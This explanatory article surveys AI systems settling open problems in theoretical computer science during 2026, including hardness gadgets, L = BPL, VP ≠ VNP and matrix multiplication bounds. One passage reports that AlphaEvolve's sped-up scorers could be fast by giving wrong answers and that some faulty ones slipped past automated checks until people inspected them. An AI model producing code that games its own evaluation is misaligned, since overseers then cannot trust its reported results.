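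The proof is a reduction from equations x + y + z = t, where each value is 0, 1 or 2 and only the remainder after division by 3 matters. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can hold at once from systems in which no more than about a third can. A *gadget* is a small network that replaces one equation. Three of its points stand for x, y and z, and their colours represent the values. The remaining points help a colouring get more links right when the equation holds than when it fails. With AlphaEvolve's gadgets, some colouring gets about 57/62 of the links right for the first kind of system, and none gets more than about 55/62 right for the second. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed more than 55/57 of the maximum could therefore tell the two kinds apart.

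The team also found gadgets for MAX-4-CUT, which allows four colours, and for the metric travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of places. A higher factor is a stronger result for the second problem because the aim is to minimize.

| Problem | Earlier hardness factor | With AlphaEvolve's gadgets | Check of the final gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.985 using gadgets; 16/17 ≈ 0.941 by another method | 55/57 ≈ 0.965 | Brute force, up to 14 points |
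| MAX-4-CUT | 0.988 | 0.987 | Brute force, 19 points |
| Travelling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 | Brute force, up to about 11! (40 million) constraints |

Checking gadgets was the main obstacle, because scoring one exactly means finding its best colourings, and the number of colourings grows exponentially with the number of points. A network of 14 points has 3¹⁴, or nearly 5 million, colourings with three colours. One of 19 points has 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, with four. The team therefore had AlphaEvolve improve the scorer as well, and it produced versions about 10,000 times as fast. Because a scorer can be fast by giving wrong answers, the team tested each new one on sample networks and had a second language model examine the code. Either check alone let faulty scorers through, so people also inspected the final ones. The theorems don't depend on the fast scorers being correct, because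 a slow program that tries every possibility checked the final gadgets.

People still had to prove the general theorem that turns a gadget's score into a hardness factor for networks of every size. For the travelling salesman problem, they also had to reorganize earlier proofs, which treated the gadget and everything around it as one object, before AlphaEvolve could vary the gadget alone. In the old gadget, satisfying the equation took 13 units of travel and violating it took at least 14. In the new one, they take 10 and 11, so the same one-unit penalty is a larger share of the tour.

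Being able to check candidates quickly does not guarantee finding a solution. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. When Nagda and colleagues wrote their paper, 668 was the smallest multiple of four for which nobody had found a grid of that size. A computer can check a candidate almost instantly, but AlphaEvolve couldn't find a grid of size 668, or even one of size 428, which people had published in 2005. An evolutionary search needs a score that rises as candidates get closer to the goal, and for some problems nobody knows a good one.

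Nagda and colleagues expected that beating AlphaEvolve would generally require methods other than gadgets. About a year later, Ni (2026) beat it with smaller gadgets in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut*. An AI system ran the searches, found the arguments and drafted the paper under Ni's direction. AlphaEvolve's gadgets for t = 1 and t = 2 were large because MAX-3-CUT treats all colours alike while these equations do not, so the network needed extra points to fix which colour meant 0, 1 or 2.

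Ni avoids this with a trick. Replacing every value by its negative turns a solution of x + y + z = 1 into a solution of x + y + z = 2. If no choice of values satisfies more than a third of the equations, then no choice makes more than about two thirds of them true up to sign. For t = 1 and t = 2 the gadget therefore only has to detect whether the sum is nonzero, which happens exactly when two of the three colours match and the third differs. Four points can do that. Link x, y and z in a triangle, and join a fourth point to each of them by a link that counts three times:

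- If exactly two colours match, the triangle contributes 2 and the fourth point takes the unused colour and contributes 9, for a total of 11.
- If all three match, the triangle contributes 0 and the fourth point 9, for a total of 9.
- If all three differ, the triangle contributes 3, but the fourth point has to match one of them and contributes only 6, again for a total of 9.

Together with AlphaEvolve's own gadget for t = 0, this gives a factor of 27/29, or about 0.931, which also beats the 16/17 that had stood since 2012. A person can verify it in a few minutes. Ni also proves that no gadget reduction from these equations can do better under the same kind of analysis, which AlphaEvolve could not have established by finding more gadgets.

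But another proof had probably superseded the three-colour bound before Ni's paper appeared. Ni notes that 0.836 is the best possible factor for MAX-3-CUT if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and OpenAI's October release included a proof of that conjecture.

### What the laboratories disclose

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out what mathematicians want to know about results produced with AI. AGMAI, an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, drew on more than 600 survey replies to write it. It asks laboratories to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to state how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

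OpenAI's August announcement came before these requests and met few of them. It put the computing needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, but didn't make clear whether that was the total or the cost of each. Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed. One outside test suggests that the methods were not very special. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said a public Claude model had reproduced about half the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access.

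OpenAI disclosed more about its October release. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that the company published statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results. If it spent as long on its failures as on its successes, each family took the equivalent of nearer 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, and that the exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function.

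Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, which a computer can check. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi.

OpenAI's October announcement does not name the model or mention the prompts. Neither announcement explains how the company trained its models, including how it rewarded proofs that have no final answer to compare. A competitor would probably most like to know this. Google DeepMind's papers give more detail about the systems built around the models. Tsoukalas and colleagues name the models and report costs, failures and the number of problems tried. But they do not describe how Google trained Gemini, the model they relied on most.

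### Which research tasks provide a training signal?

Proof suits these methods because every attempt can be checked automatically, even on problems that nobody has solved. A verdict from Lean is also hard to fake. According to eWeek's summary of his view, the AI researcher Gary Marcus adds that mathematics offers endless synthetic practice, unlike cancer research or military strategy. A developer can generate millions of statements and use the checker to identify which proof attempts succeed.

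Finding algorithms is nearly as suitable for training. A computer can test whether a program gives right answers and how long it takes on sample inputs, although a worst-case guarantee still needs a proof. AI can also be trained to check proofs written in prose, using Lean's check of a formalized version to grade its judgments. Finding some connections between areas is suitable too, because a reduction from one problem to another is itself a theorem.

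There is no such automatic test for modelling, definitions, choice of questions or explanation. A compiler can confirm that a definition is well formed, but not that it is worth having. The theorems that showed the power of interactive proofs came about five years after the definition, which is far too long a delay for a training loop that needs thousands of evaluations an hour.

Trainers can instead use ratings by people or other models, and AlphaProof Nexus already uses a model's ratings to rank unfinished proofs. Lean checks the proofs in that system, so a bad rating can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. A model that learned to write definitions from ratings alone would learn what the raters like, and conference reviewers have a record of undervaluing new concepts.

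## Which problems in theoretical computer science has AI solved?

Between August and early December 2026, AI systems settled open problems in most parts of theoretical computer science. Nearly all the results are proofs or algorithms. They came in bursts, with ten in August, several hundred on 6 October, and another run in November. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

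### Ten results in August

In August, OpenAI announced ten results on topics ranging from sphere packing to group theory. Only some belong to theoretical computer science, including tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes, a lower bound for computing the permanent (a close relative of the determinant), and theorems about quantum games and lattices that researchers had wanted for years.

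In the games, a referee sends one question to each of two players, who cannot communicate, and decides from their answers whether they win. Suppose their best strategy wins 90% of the time. If they played 100 rounds independently with that strategy, they would win every round with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. They can sometimes do better when the referee sends the questions for all 100 rounds at once, because each player sees all 100 of their questions before answering any. Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance of winning every round still shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Theorists use this to make the error in an interactive proof tiny without adding messages.

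Players who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate in ways that Raz's proof does not cover. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls spending a couple of years on this case in graduate school. That work led to a 2016 proof that the players' chance of winning every repetition shrinks at least polynomially, according to further remarks by Yuen that thezvi quotes. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Yuen tried using GPT-5.5 to prove that the chance shrinks exponentially, but it made little progress. OpenAI's newer model proved the exponential version for all two-player games.

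A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. OpenAI's model proved that it is NP-hard even to find a lattice point at most nᶜ times as far from the target as the nearest one, where n is the number of dimensions and c is some fixed positive number. Earlier proofs covered only factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of n.

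Several encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on lattice problems, but the theorem does not show that those schemes are safe. It concerns the hardest lattices and a fairly tight approximation, while the schemes use random lattices, and even a much looser approximation would break them.

### The October release

The 6 October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. According to Free Press Journal, a family can include a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

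The model produced about one family for every 11 problems. Some families contain only partial progress, so the model fully solved a smaller share. But its successes were not limited to easy or neglected problems. They include 90 of the top 500 open problems in all of mathematics, according to a tally by Proof of Atlas that thezvi relays.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has followed the results closely on a blog. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he picked out more than ten results from the October release that mattered most to his own work. Two of them, the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL, had each occupied a whole community of researchers.

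### The Unique Games Conjecture

A *unique game* is a colouring puzzle on a network. Each point gets one of k colours, and each link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. For example, if the colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the rule for a link between points A and B might require B's number to be one more than A's, with 0 coming after 2.

A colouring that obeys every rule is easy to find if one exists. An algorithm can pick a point, try each colour there, and use the rules to work out the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken, because one broken rule can make every later colour wrong.

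In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem then becomes extremely hard. For any small positive number ε, there should be some number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of network:

- those in which some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules
- those in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction ε

If ε is 1%, no efficient algorithm could reliably tell a network that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable, unless P equals NP.

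The conjecture became famous for its consequences. MAX-CUT is the two-colour version of MAX-3-CUT, and an algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum. NP-hardness proofs had ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or about 0.941. Khot and others showed that if the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.878. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many local conditions as possible. If the conjecture is true, a standard technique called semidefinite programming gives the best guarantee that any efficient algorithm can for all of these problems.

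By 2018 researchers had proved a weaker version, with one half in place of 1 − ε, but many experts still doubted the full conjecture. OpenAI's model proved the full version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose first impressions Aaronson reproduces, noted that the release also contains direct proofs of the best possible hardness for MAX-CUT and the other constraint problems. These proofs do not rely on the conjecture, so its main consequences would hold even if somebody found a mistake in its proof. Like all NP-hardness results, they still depend on P ≠ NP to rule out efficient algorithms.

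### L = BPL

L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with very little memory. The algorithm can reread its input any number of times, but its own memory can hold only about log n bits, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to store a few positions in the input but far too little to copy it. In an input of a billion characters, a position takes 30 bits. BPL is defined the same way, except that the algorithm can flip coins and is allowed a small chance of giving a wrong answer.

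An algorithm can use random choices to check whether two points in a network are connected while using very little memory. It starts at one point and wanders at random, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken. After about n³ steps in a network of n points, it has almost certainly visited every point it can reach. In 2004 Omer Reingold found an algorithm that solves the same problem with equally little memory and no randomness.

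Nobody could do the same for every such algorithm. In the 1990s Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou showed how to remove the coin flips, but their method raised the memory from log n to (log n)^1.5. For an input of a billion characters, that is an increase from 30 bits to about 164, ignoring constants. OpenAI's model proved that the memory never has to grow by more than a constant factor, so L and BPL are the same class.

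Few people doubted this conjecture, unlike the Unique Games Conjecture. The larger related conjecture, P = BPP, says that coin flips never save more than a polynomial amount of time. It remains open because the proof for small memory does not carry over to algorithms that may use as much memory as they have time to fill.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The next major result was a proof of an important conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof on 6 November and had found it with its own research system and an unreleased Claude model. The system found a complete proof on the third day of computing and later improved it twice.

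The question is whether quantum computers can be much faster on problems that have no structure to exploit. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring works because its input has a repeating pattern. For a yes-or-no problem whose input is a long string of random bits, the question becomes whether a quantum computer could still answer with far fewer queries to the string than an ordinary computer.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes how he and Andris Ambainis turned this into a question about polynomials in 2009. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from input to input, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary algorithm can then imitate the quantum one:

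1. Look up the most influential bit and substitute its value into the polynomial.
2. Repeat until no influential bit is left.
3. The polynomial is now almost constant, so its value gives the answer.

The number of looks is polynomial in T, and the method works for most inputs. For a polynomial of degree d, the new proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, which is enough for this argument.

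The theorem rules out a speed-up that most researchers did not expect. It does not affect factoring or simulating chemistry, where quantum computers exploit structure. Aaronson was surprised that the October release did not include the theorem, and assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove it. If so, a different system succeeded with several days of computing after an attempt that used much less computing had failed, which is a reason to treat October's failures as provisional.

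### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, both are sums of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that compute the determinant in about n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps.

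In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is inherently harder to compute than the determinant. The determinant belongs to VP, the class of polynomials that a circuit can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP also allows sums over exponentially many cases, and the permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in it. Valiant's conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, therefore means that no circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent.

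In August, AI proved a lower bound of about n² log log n operations for the circuit, barely more than the n² entries it has to read. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, found this the most exciting of the ten, though commenters replied that slightly stronger bounds already existed for other polynomials. In October, OpenAI's model proved a related bound. To write the permanent of an n × n grid as the determinant of a larger grid, the larger grid needs at least about n³ rows, up from the previous bound of n².

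On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of the full conjecture. OpenAI followed six hours later, according to Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two lower bounds, which up to a constant in the exponent are:

- Anthropic: 2^((log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: 2^((log n)^(5/4))

Any polynomial nᶜ equals 2^(c log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constants set to 1, Anthropic's bound passes n³ when n reaches 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and OpenAI's does so when n reaches 2⁸¹. Both bounds are far below the 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, so the true difficulty of computing the permanent is still uncertain.

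Both proofs cover every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow calls VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but explains that it does not settle P versus NP. The circuits in Valiant's conjecture can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also manipulate individual bits, which may make it much more powerful. For example, an algorithm can try random inputs to quickly test whether a circuit that adds and multiplies always outputs zero, but the matching question for circuits of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, which work on bits, is NP-complete.

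### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers, produces a third. Each of its n² entries is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by applying his method recursively, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

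By 1990 the record was 2.376, and the next 36 years lowered it by only about 0.005. Then OpenAI's October release brought it down to 2.25, or 9/4. This is what the exponents mean for matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Exponent | Operations at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
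| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 10⁸ |

OpenAI's October bound was for matrices of complex numbers, and a separate project soon extended it to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent cannot go below 9/4, although many theorists had expected it to keep falling to 2. Any circuit that multiplies n × n matrices using the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, however many additions it uses, which is 500 million for n = 10,000.

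The lower bound surprised experts more than the value did. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had suggested in October that 9/4 looked neat enough to be the final answer. He meant only that people might stop improving it, and had not considered that anyone might prove it optimal.

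The proof uses a simpler task, checking whether a list contains a repeated item. A circuit can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an exponent below 9/4 would provide identities for compressing many of these circuits into one. The combined circuit would be smaller than the task allows, which is a contradiction.

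None of this speeds up real computers yet. The November result is a limit and contains no faster method. The October algorithm is faster only when n is large enough, because the exponent leaves out the constant factor. If that constant were, hypothetically, a million times larger than the schoolbook method's, the algorithm would be faster only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means n above 100 million. One matrix of that size would fill about 80 petabytes of storage at eight bytes an entry. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* adds that memory access, parallel processing and hardware design also affect real speed.

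The same paper contained another important theorem that OpenAI had not announced. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed it while reading the argument about repeated items. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that any circuit of ordinary logic gates that finds repeats needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive number a. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) explains that every earlier bound for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to n, although researchers had tried to do better since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks the theorem may matter more than the exponent itself, because it applies to general circuits, not only arithmetic ones.

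### Which results have machine-checked proofs?

Most of the prominent results now have Lean proofs, though a few of those cover less than the written paper does.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten August results | August | Yes, all ten |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | Yes |
| L = BPL | 6 October | Added by mid-October |
| Matrix exponent at most 9/4 | 6 October | Yes, in the extension to every field |
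| Faster integer multiplication | 6 October | Yes, by outside contributors |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | Yes |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Yes, from both laboratories |
| Matrix exponent at least 9/4 | 24 November | Yes, for circuits without division |
| Fourier transform bounds | 24 November | Yes, for the main claims |
| Circuit bound for finding repeats | 24 November | Not in full |

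Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has also passed three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the Lean version of the lower bound for matrix multiplication leaves out division, which the paper allows. The Lean version is still enough to rebut the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's claim that the exponent is 2, unless his method depends on division.

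L = BPL took longer because theorems about complexity classes are awkward to formalize. Fortnow gives an example on the blog Computational Complexity. One step in a classic proof about algorithms that flip coins compares strings bit by bit and combines the answers with OR. The step obviously takes polynomial time, so no paper would include a proof of that. But Lean requires a proof that a Turing machine can do it in polynomial time, which is very laborious to write.

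The mathematicians Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen have objected that OpenAI's formal and written proofs do not match. This is a good reason to be careful with the written proof, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem as long as the formal *statement* is right.

Fewer than half of October's main results had Lean versions at first, and OpenAI has since added more. The rest, which included the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew, deserve less confidence.

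### How the results spread across the field

Algorithms and complexity theory have changed most. Besides its matrix multiplication result, OpenAI's model found a nearly linear-time algorithm for pairing up as many linked points as possible in a sparse network, and an efficient way to estimate how many perfect pairings a network has. Anthropic's AI found slightly faster algorithms for two problems that researchers had used to gauge how hard other problems are: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. OpenAI and Anthropic also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in November three researchers published an AI-generated linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees.

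Some of these improvements are tiny. Since 2019 the fastest known way to multiply two n-digit numbers had taken about n log n steps, which many people thought was optimal. OpenAI's model reduced this to n(log n)^(1−κ), with κ equal to 2⁻⁸². Outside contributors then raised κ to 2^(−14.38), or about 0.00005. For numbers a billion bits long, even the improved version saves less than 0.02% of the steps, ignoring constants. The result is interesting because it shows that n log n is not the limit.

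Since the 1960s, the standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of n samples into its frequencies, has taken about n log n steps. The October release improved this by an equally small amount. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a much larger improvement, a method that takes roughly n√(log n) steps, with a proof that no circuit of the same kind can do essentially better. For a million samples, that is between four and five steps per sample instead of 20, again ignoring constants.

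AI has done almost as well in quantum computing. The October release included a proof that a standard kind of shallow quantum circuit cannot compute whether the number of 1s in its input is odd, a problem open since 1999. Another result showed that a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on n quantum bits, given a suitable table of yes-or-no answers to consult, although the proof gives no efficient way to make the table. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007 whether this was possible, and most experts expected that it wasn't. In November Yupan Liu, working with AI, proved QIP(2) = PSPACE, a theorem about quantum interactive proofs.

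Fewer results have been reported in cryptography, though the closest vector result is relevant to it. Scientific American describes two preprints, released on the same day, that proved the same theorem in quantum cryptography. Both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption by late November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). The public record may be misleading, because a laboratory that found such a break would have good reason to keep it secret. Aaronson is virtually certain, based on several sources, that laboratories are withholding at least one major cryptographic result, but he does not know exactly what it is.

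AI has contributed least to learning theory, which studies how much data or computing a machine needs to learn something. None of the ten August results concerned it. The clearest advance is on a quantum problem called shadow tomography, where the aim is to predict the results of m different measurements on an unknown quantum state from as few copies of it as possible. Four researchers, with main ideas from ChatGPT, reduced the number of copies needed to about log m × √(log d)/ε³, where d measures the size of the state and ε is the permitted error. The best lower bound is log m/ε², so the optimal number is still unknown.

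Cryptography and learning theory may also have fewer problems suited to AI. Much of the work in both fields is deciding how to define security and learning, whereas AI systems have had their best results on conjectures that people had already stated precisely.

### What remains open

P versus NP is still listed as unsolved by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). Fortnow sees no good approach to it, while Aaronson felt after the results of 24 November that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Zamir's view was between theirs. He suggested in Infobae that the circuit bound for finding repeats might have raised the chance of a solution from 1% to 5%.

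That bound is far from enough to prove P ≠ NP. One way to prove it is to show that some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than every polynomial, but n(log n)ᵃ exceeds n by only a power of a logarithm. The bound for this problem could not be much larger, because sorting the list already finds repeats quickly. The method would have to give a vastly stronger bound for a much harder problem, such as 3-SAT.

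Among the field's other well-known questions, these were still open at the latest report:

- Whether P equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even this weaker separation has no proof.
- Whether P equals BPP.
- How many operations the permanent needs, between the new lower bound and 2ⁿ.
- Whether the 9/4 limit on matrix multiplication also applies to circuits that work on individual bits. Gasarch expects that it does.
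- How fast an algorithm can find three numbers that add up to zero. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, and Gasarch suggests n^1.5 as a possible limit.
- How close an efficient algorithm can get to the shortest tour in the metric travelling salesman problem. In late October the best guarantee was still a tour at most 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶ times the shortest length, while AlphaEvolve's gadgets rule out only factors below 111/110. Nathan Klein, who helped to find that algorithm, thinks the answer is 4/3.

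## How much of this work was the AI's own, and was any of it new?

People had posed nearly all of these problems before any AI system worked on them, but what else they contributed varies by result. The *human share* of a result is the part that people supplied, which may include the problem, the idea, the proof, the check or the write-up. It fell from almost everything in September 2025 to, for some results by November 2026, little more than choosing a problem, checking the answer and tidying the text.

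| Result | Who chose the problem | Main idea | Check | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of error reduction in QMA, September 2025 | Aaronson | The authors, except for one step from GPT-5 | The authors | The authors |
| Unclonable encryption, 2026 (Ragavan's version) | Ragavan | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, redirected at intervals | Ragavan | Ragavan, from the AI's draft |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's model | Lean for about 42%, outside readers afterwards | OpenAI's model |
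| Minimum spanning trees, November 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song | GPT-6.2 Astra | The authors | The authors |

A proof that an AI system finds without help may still contain no new ideas, because the system can reuse a method that people invented decades ago.

### One step in a paper on QMA

QMA is the quantum version of NP. The proof of a "yes" answer is a quantum state, and the quantum computer that checks it may make mistakes. When the answer is yes, the checker must accept some proof with probability at least 2/3. When the answer is no, it must accept any proof with probability at most 1/3. Theorists have long wanted to know whether they can redesign every such checker to always accept correct proofs. In June 2025 Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen came very close with a method that makes the chance of rejecting a correct proof doubly exponentially small, roughly 1 in 2^(2ⁿ).

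*The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) recounts what happened next. Aaronson asked Witteveen whether any method that treats the checker as a black box could do better, and about a week later the two had a proof that none could. At one point they had a large grid of numbers, E(θ), that changed with a parameter θ. They had to show that its largest eigenvalue (roughly, the most that the grid can stretch anything it multiplies) could not start near 0 and then stay absurdly close to 1 for a long time. Aaronson put this to GPT-5. The first answer took five minutes and was confident and wrong. Aaronson explained the mistake, and after a few more rounds, about half an hour in all, the model proposed looking at

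1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If one of them comes within a millionth of 1, its term alone reaches a million, so the sum records how close the largest eigenvalue gets. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in θ of limited degree, which is far easier to analyse than the largest eigenvalue itself.

Aaronson thought the two of them would have found this step unaided in a week or two. Readers soon pointed out that specialists already knew it. Sam Hopkins recognized it as a simple form of the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool for studying random matrices. Sasho Nikolov recognized it as a function that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used for almost the same purpose. A third reader, Phillip Harris, suggested multiplying the terms (1 − λ) together instead. Aaronson expected this to simplify the argument and solve one of the paper's open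 problems.

### From single steps to whole proofs

Less than a year later, AI was supplying the core of complete proofs. The two quantum cryptography preprints that credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra concern *unclonable encryption*, which hides a message in a quantum state that nobody can split into two usable parts, even if the key is revealed later. Bigganchinta, a Bengali-language science magazine, describes how each came about. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had failed to solve the problem a few years earlier and was surprised to learn at a workshop in Berkeley that it was still open. Ragavan ran four cooperating AI agents for two hours at a time, read their work at each pause, and gave new instructions where they had gone wrong. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used the same model inside software from UCLA that has AI models propose solutions and criticize them. The two teams submitted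 their papers three hours apart. Since the second team left much of the criticism to software, Ragavan's interventions may have saved time without being essential.

An example from geometry gives a figure for that saving. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that three mathematicians tried to get GPT-6 Astra Pro to find an algebraic proof of a known criterion. They gave it many rounds of mathematical guidance in the ordinary web interface, without success. A *harness* is software that calls a model many times, divides up the problem and checks the pieces. One called Pharos then found a proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes with no human intervention. It established 273 intermediate facts, only four of which appear in the final proof. When experts gave it hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 42% less. There was only one run of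 each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. If the difference is real, AI had not passed the team threshold on this problem, even though it could solve the problem alone.

People had little room to steer the AI in OpenAI's October release, because most of the results came from one fixed procedure. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. They also noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Usually someone understands a proof before it is released, but the day after this release Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, and that the race to do so had just begun.

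The division of work is clearer in the paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. The fastest earlier algorithm that did not use random choices took about n × α(n) steps, where α is a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could physically exist. Removing the α(n) factor had been an open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. Aaronson quotes Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who wrote that the main ideas of their algorithm came entirely from the model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument and then simplified it. AI's role was larger here than in the QMA paper, where it filled a gap in a proof that people had built.

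Yupan Liu also used AI to prove QIP(2) = PSPACE in November. QIP(2) is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the checker sends one quantum message and the prover sends one back. Shamir's 1989 theorem needs many ordinary messages to cover all of PSPACE. Theorists already knew that three quantum messages were enough, and Liu proved that two are. Liu's paper is usually described as "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from help with one lemma to the whole argument, so the case is poor evidence of how much of the work was human.

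People sometimes contribute after a result is public. Williams and Zamir recognized that an intermediate step in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper, a circuit bound for detecting repeats, was an important theorem. According to Fakti.bg, Zamir thinks it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed this before publication. A separate preprint stating the bound on its own appeared on 4 December.

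### The First Proof tests

All of these accounts come from people who were using AI for their own purposes, and they usually report successes. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, is a better test of what AI can do without help. Researchers contribute ten problems from their own work that they have solved but not published, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

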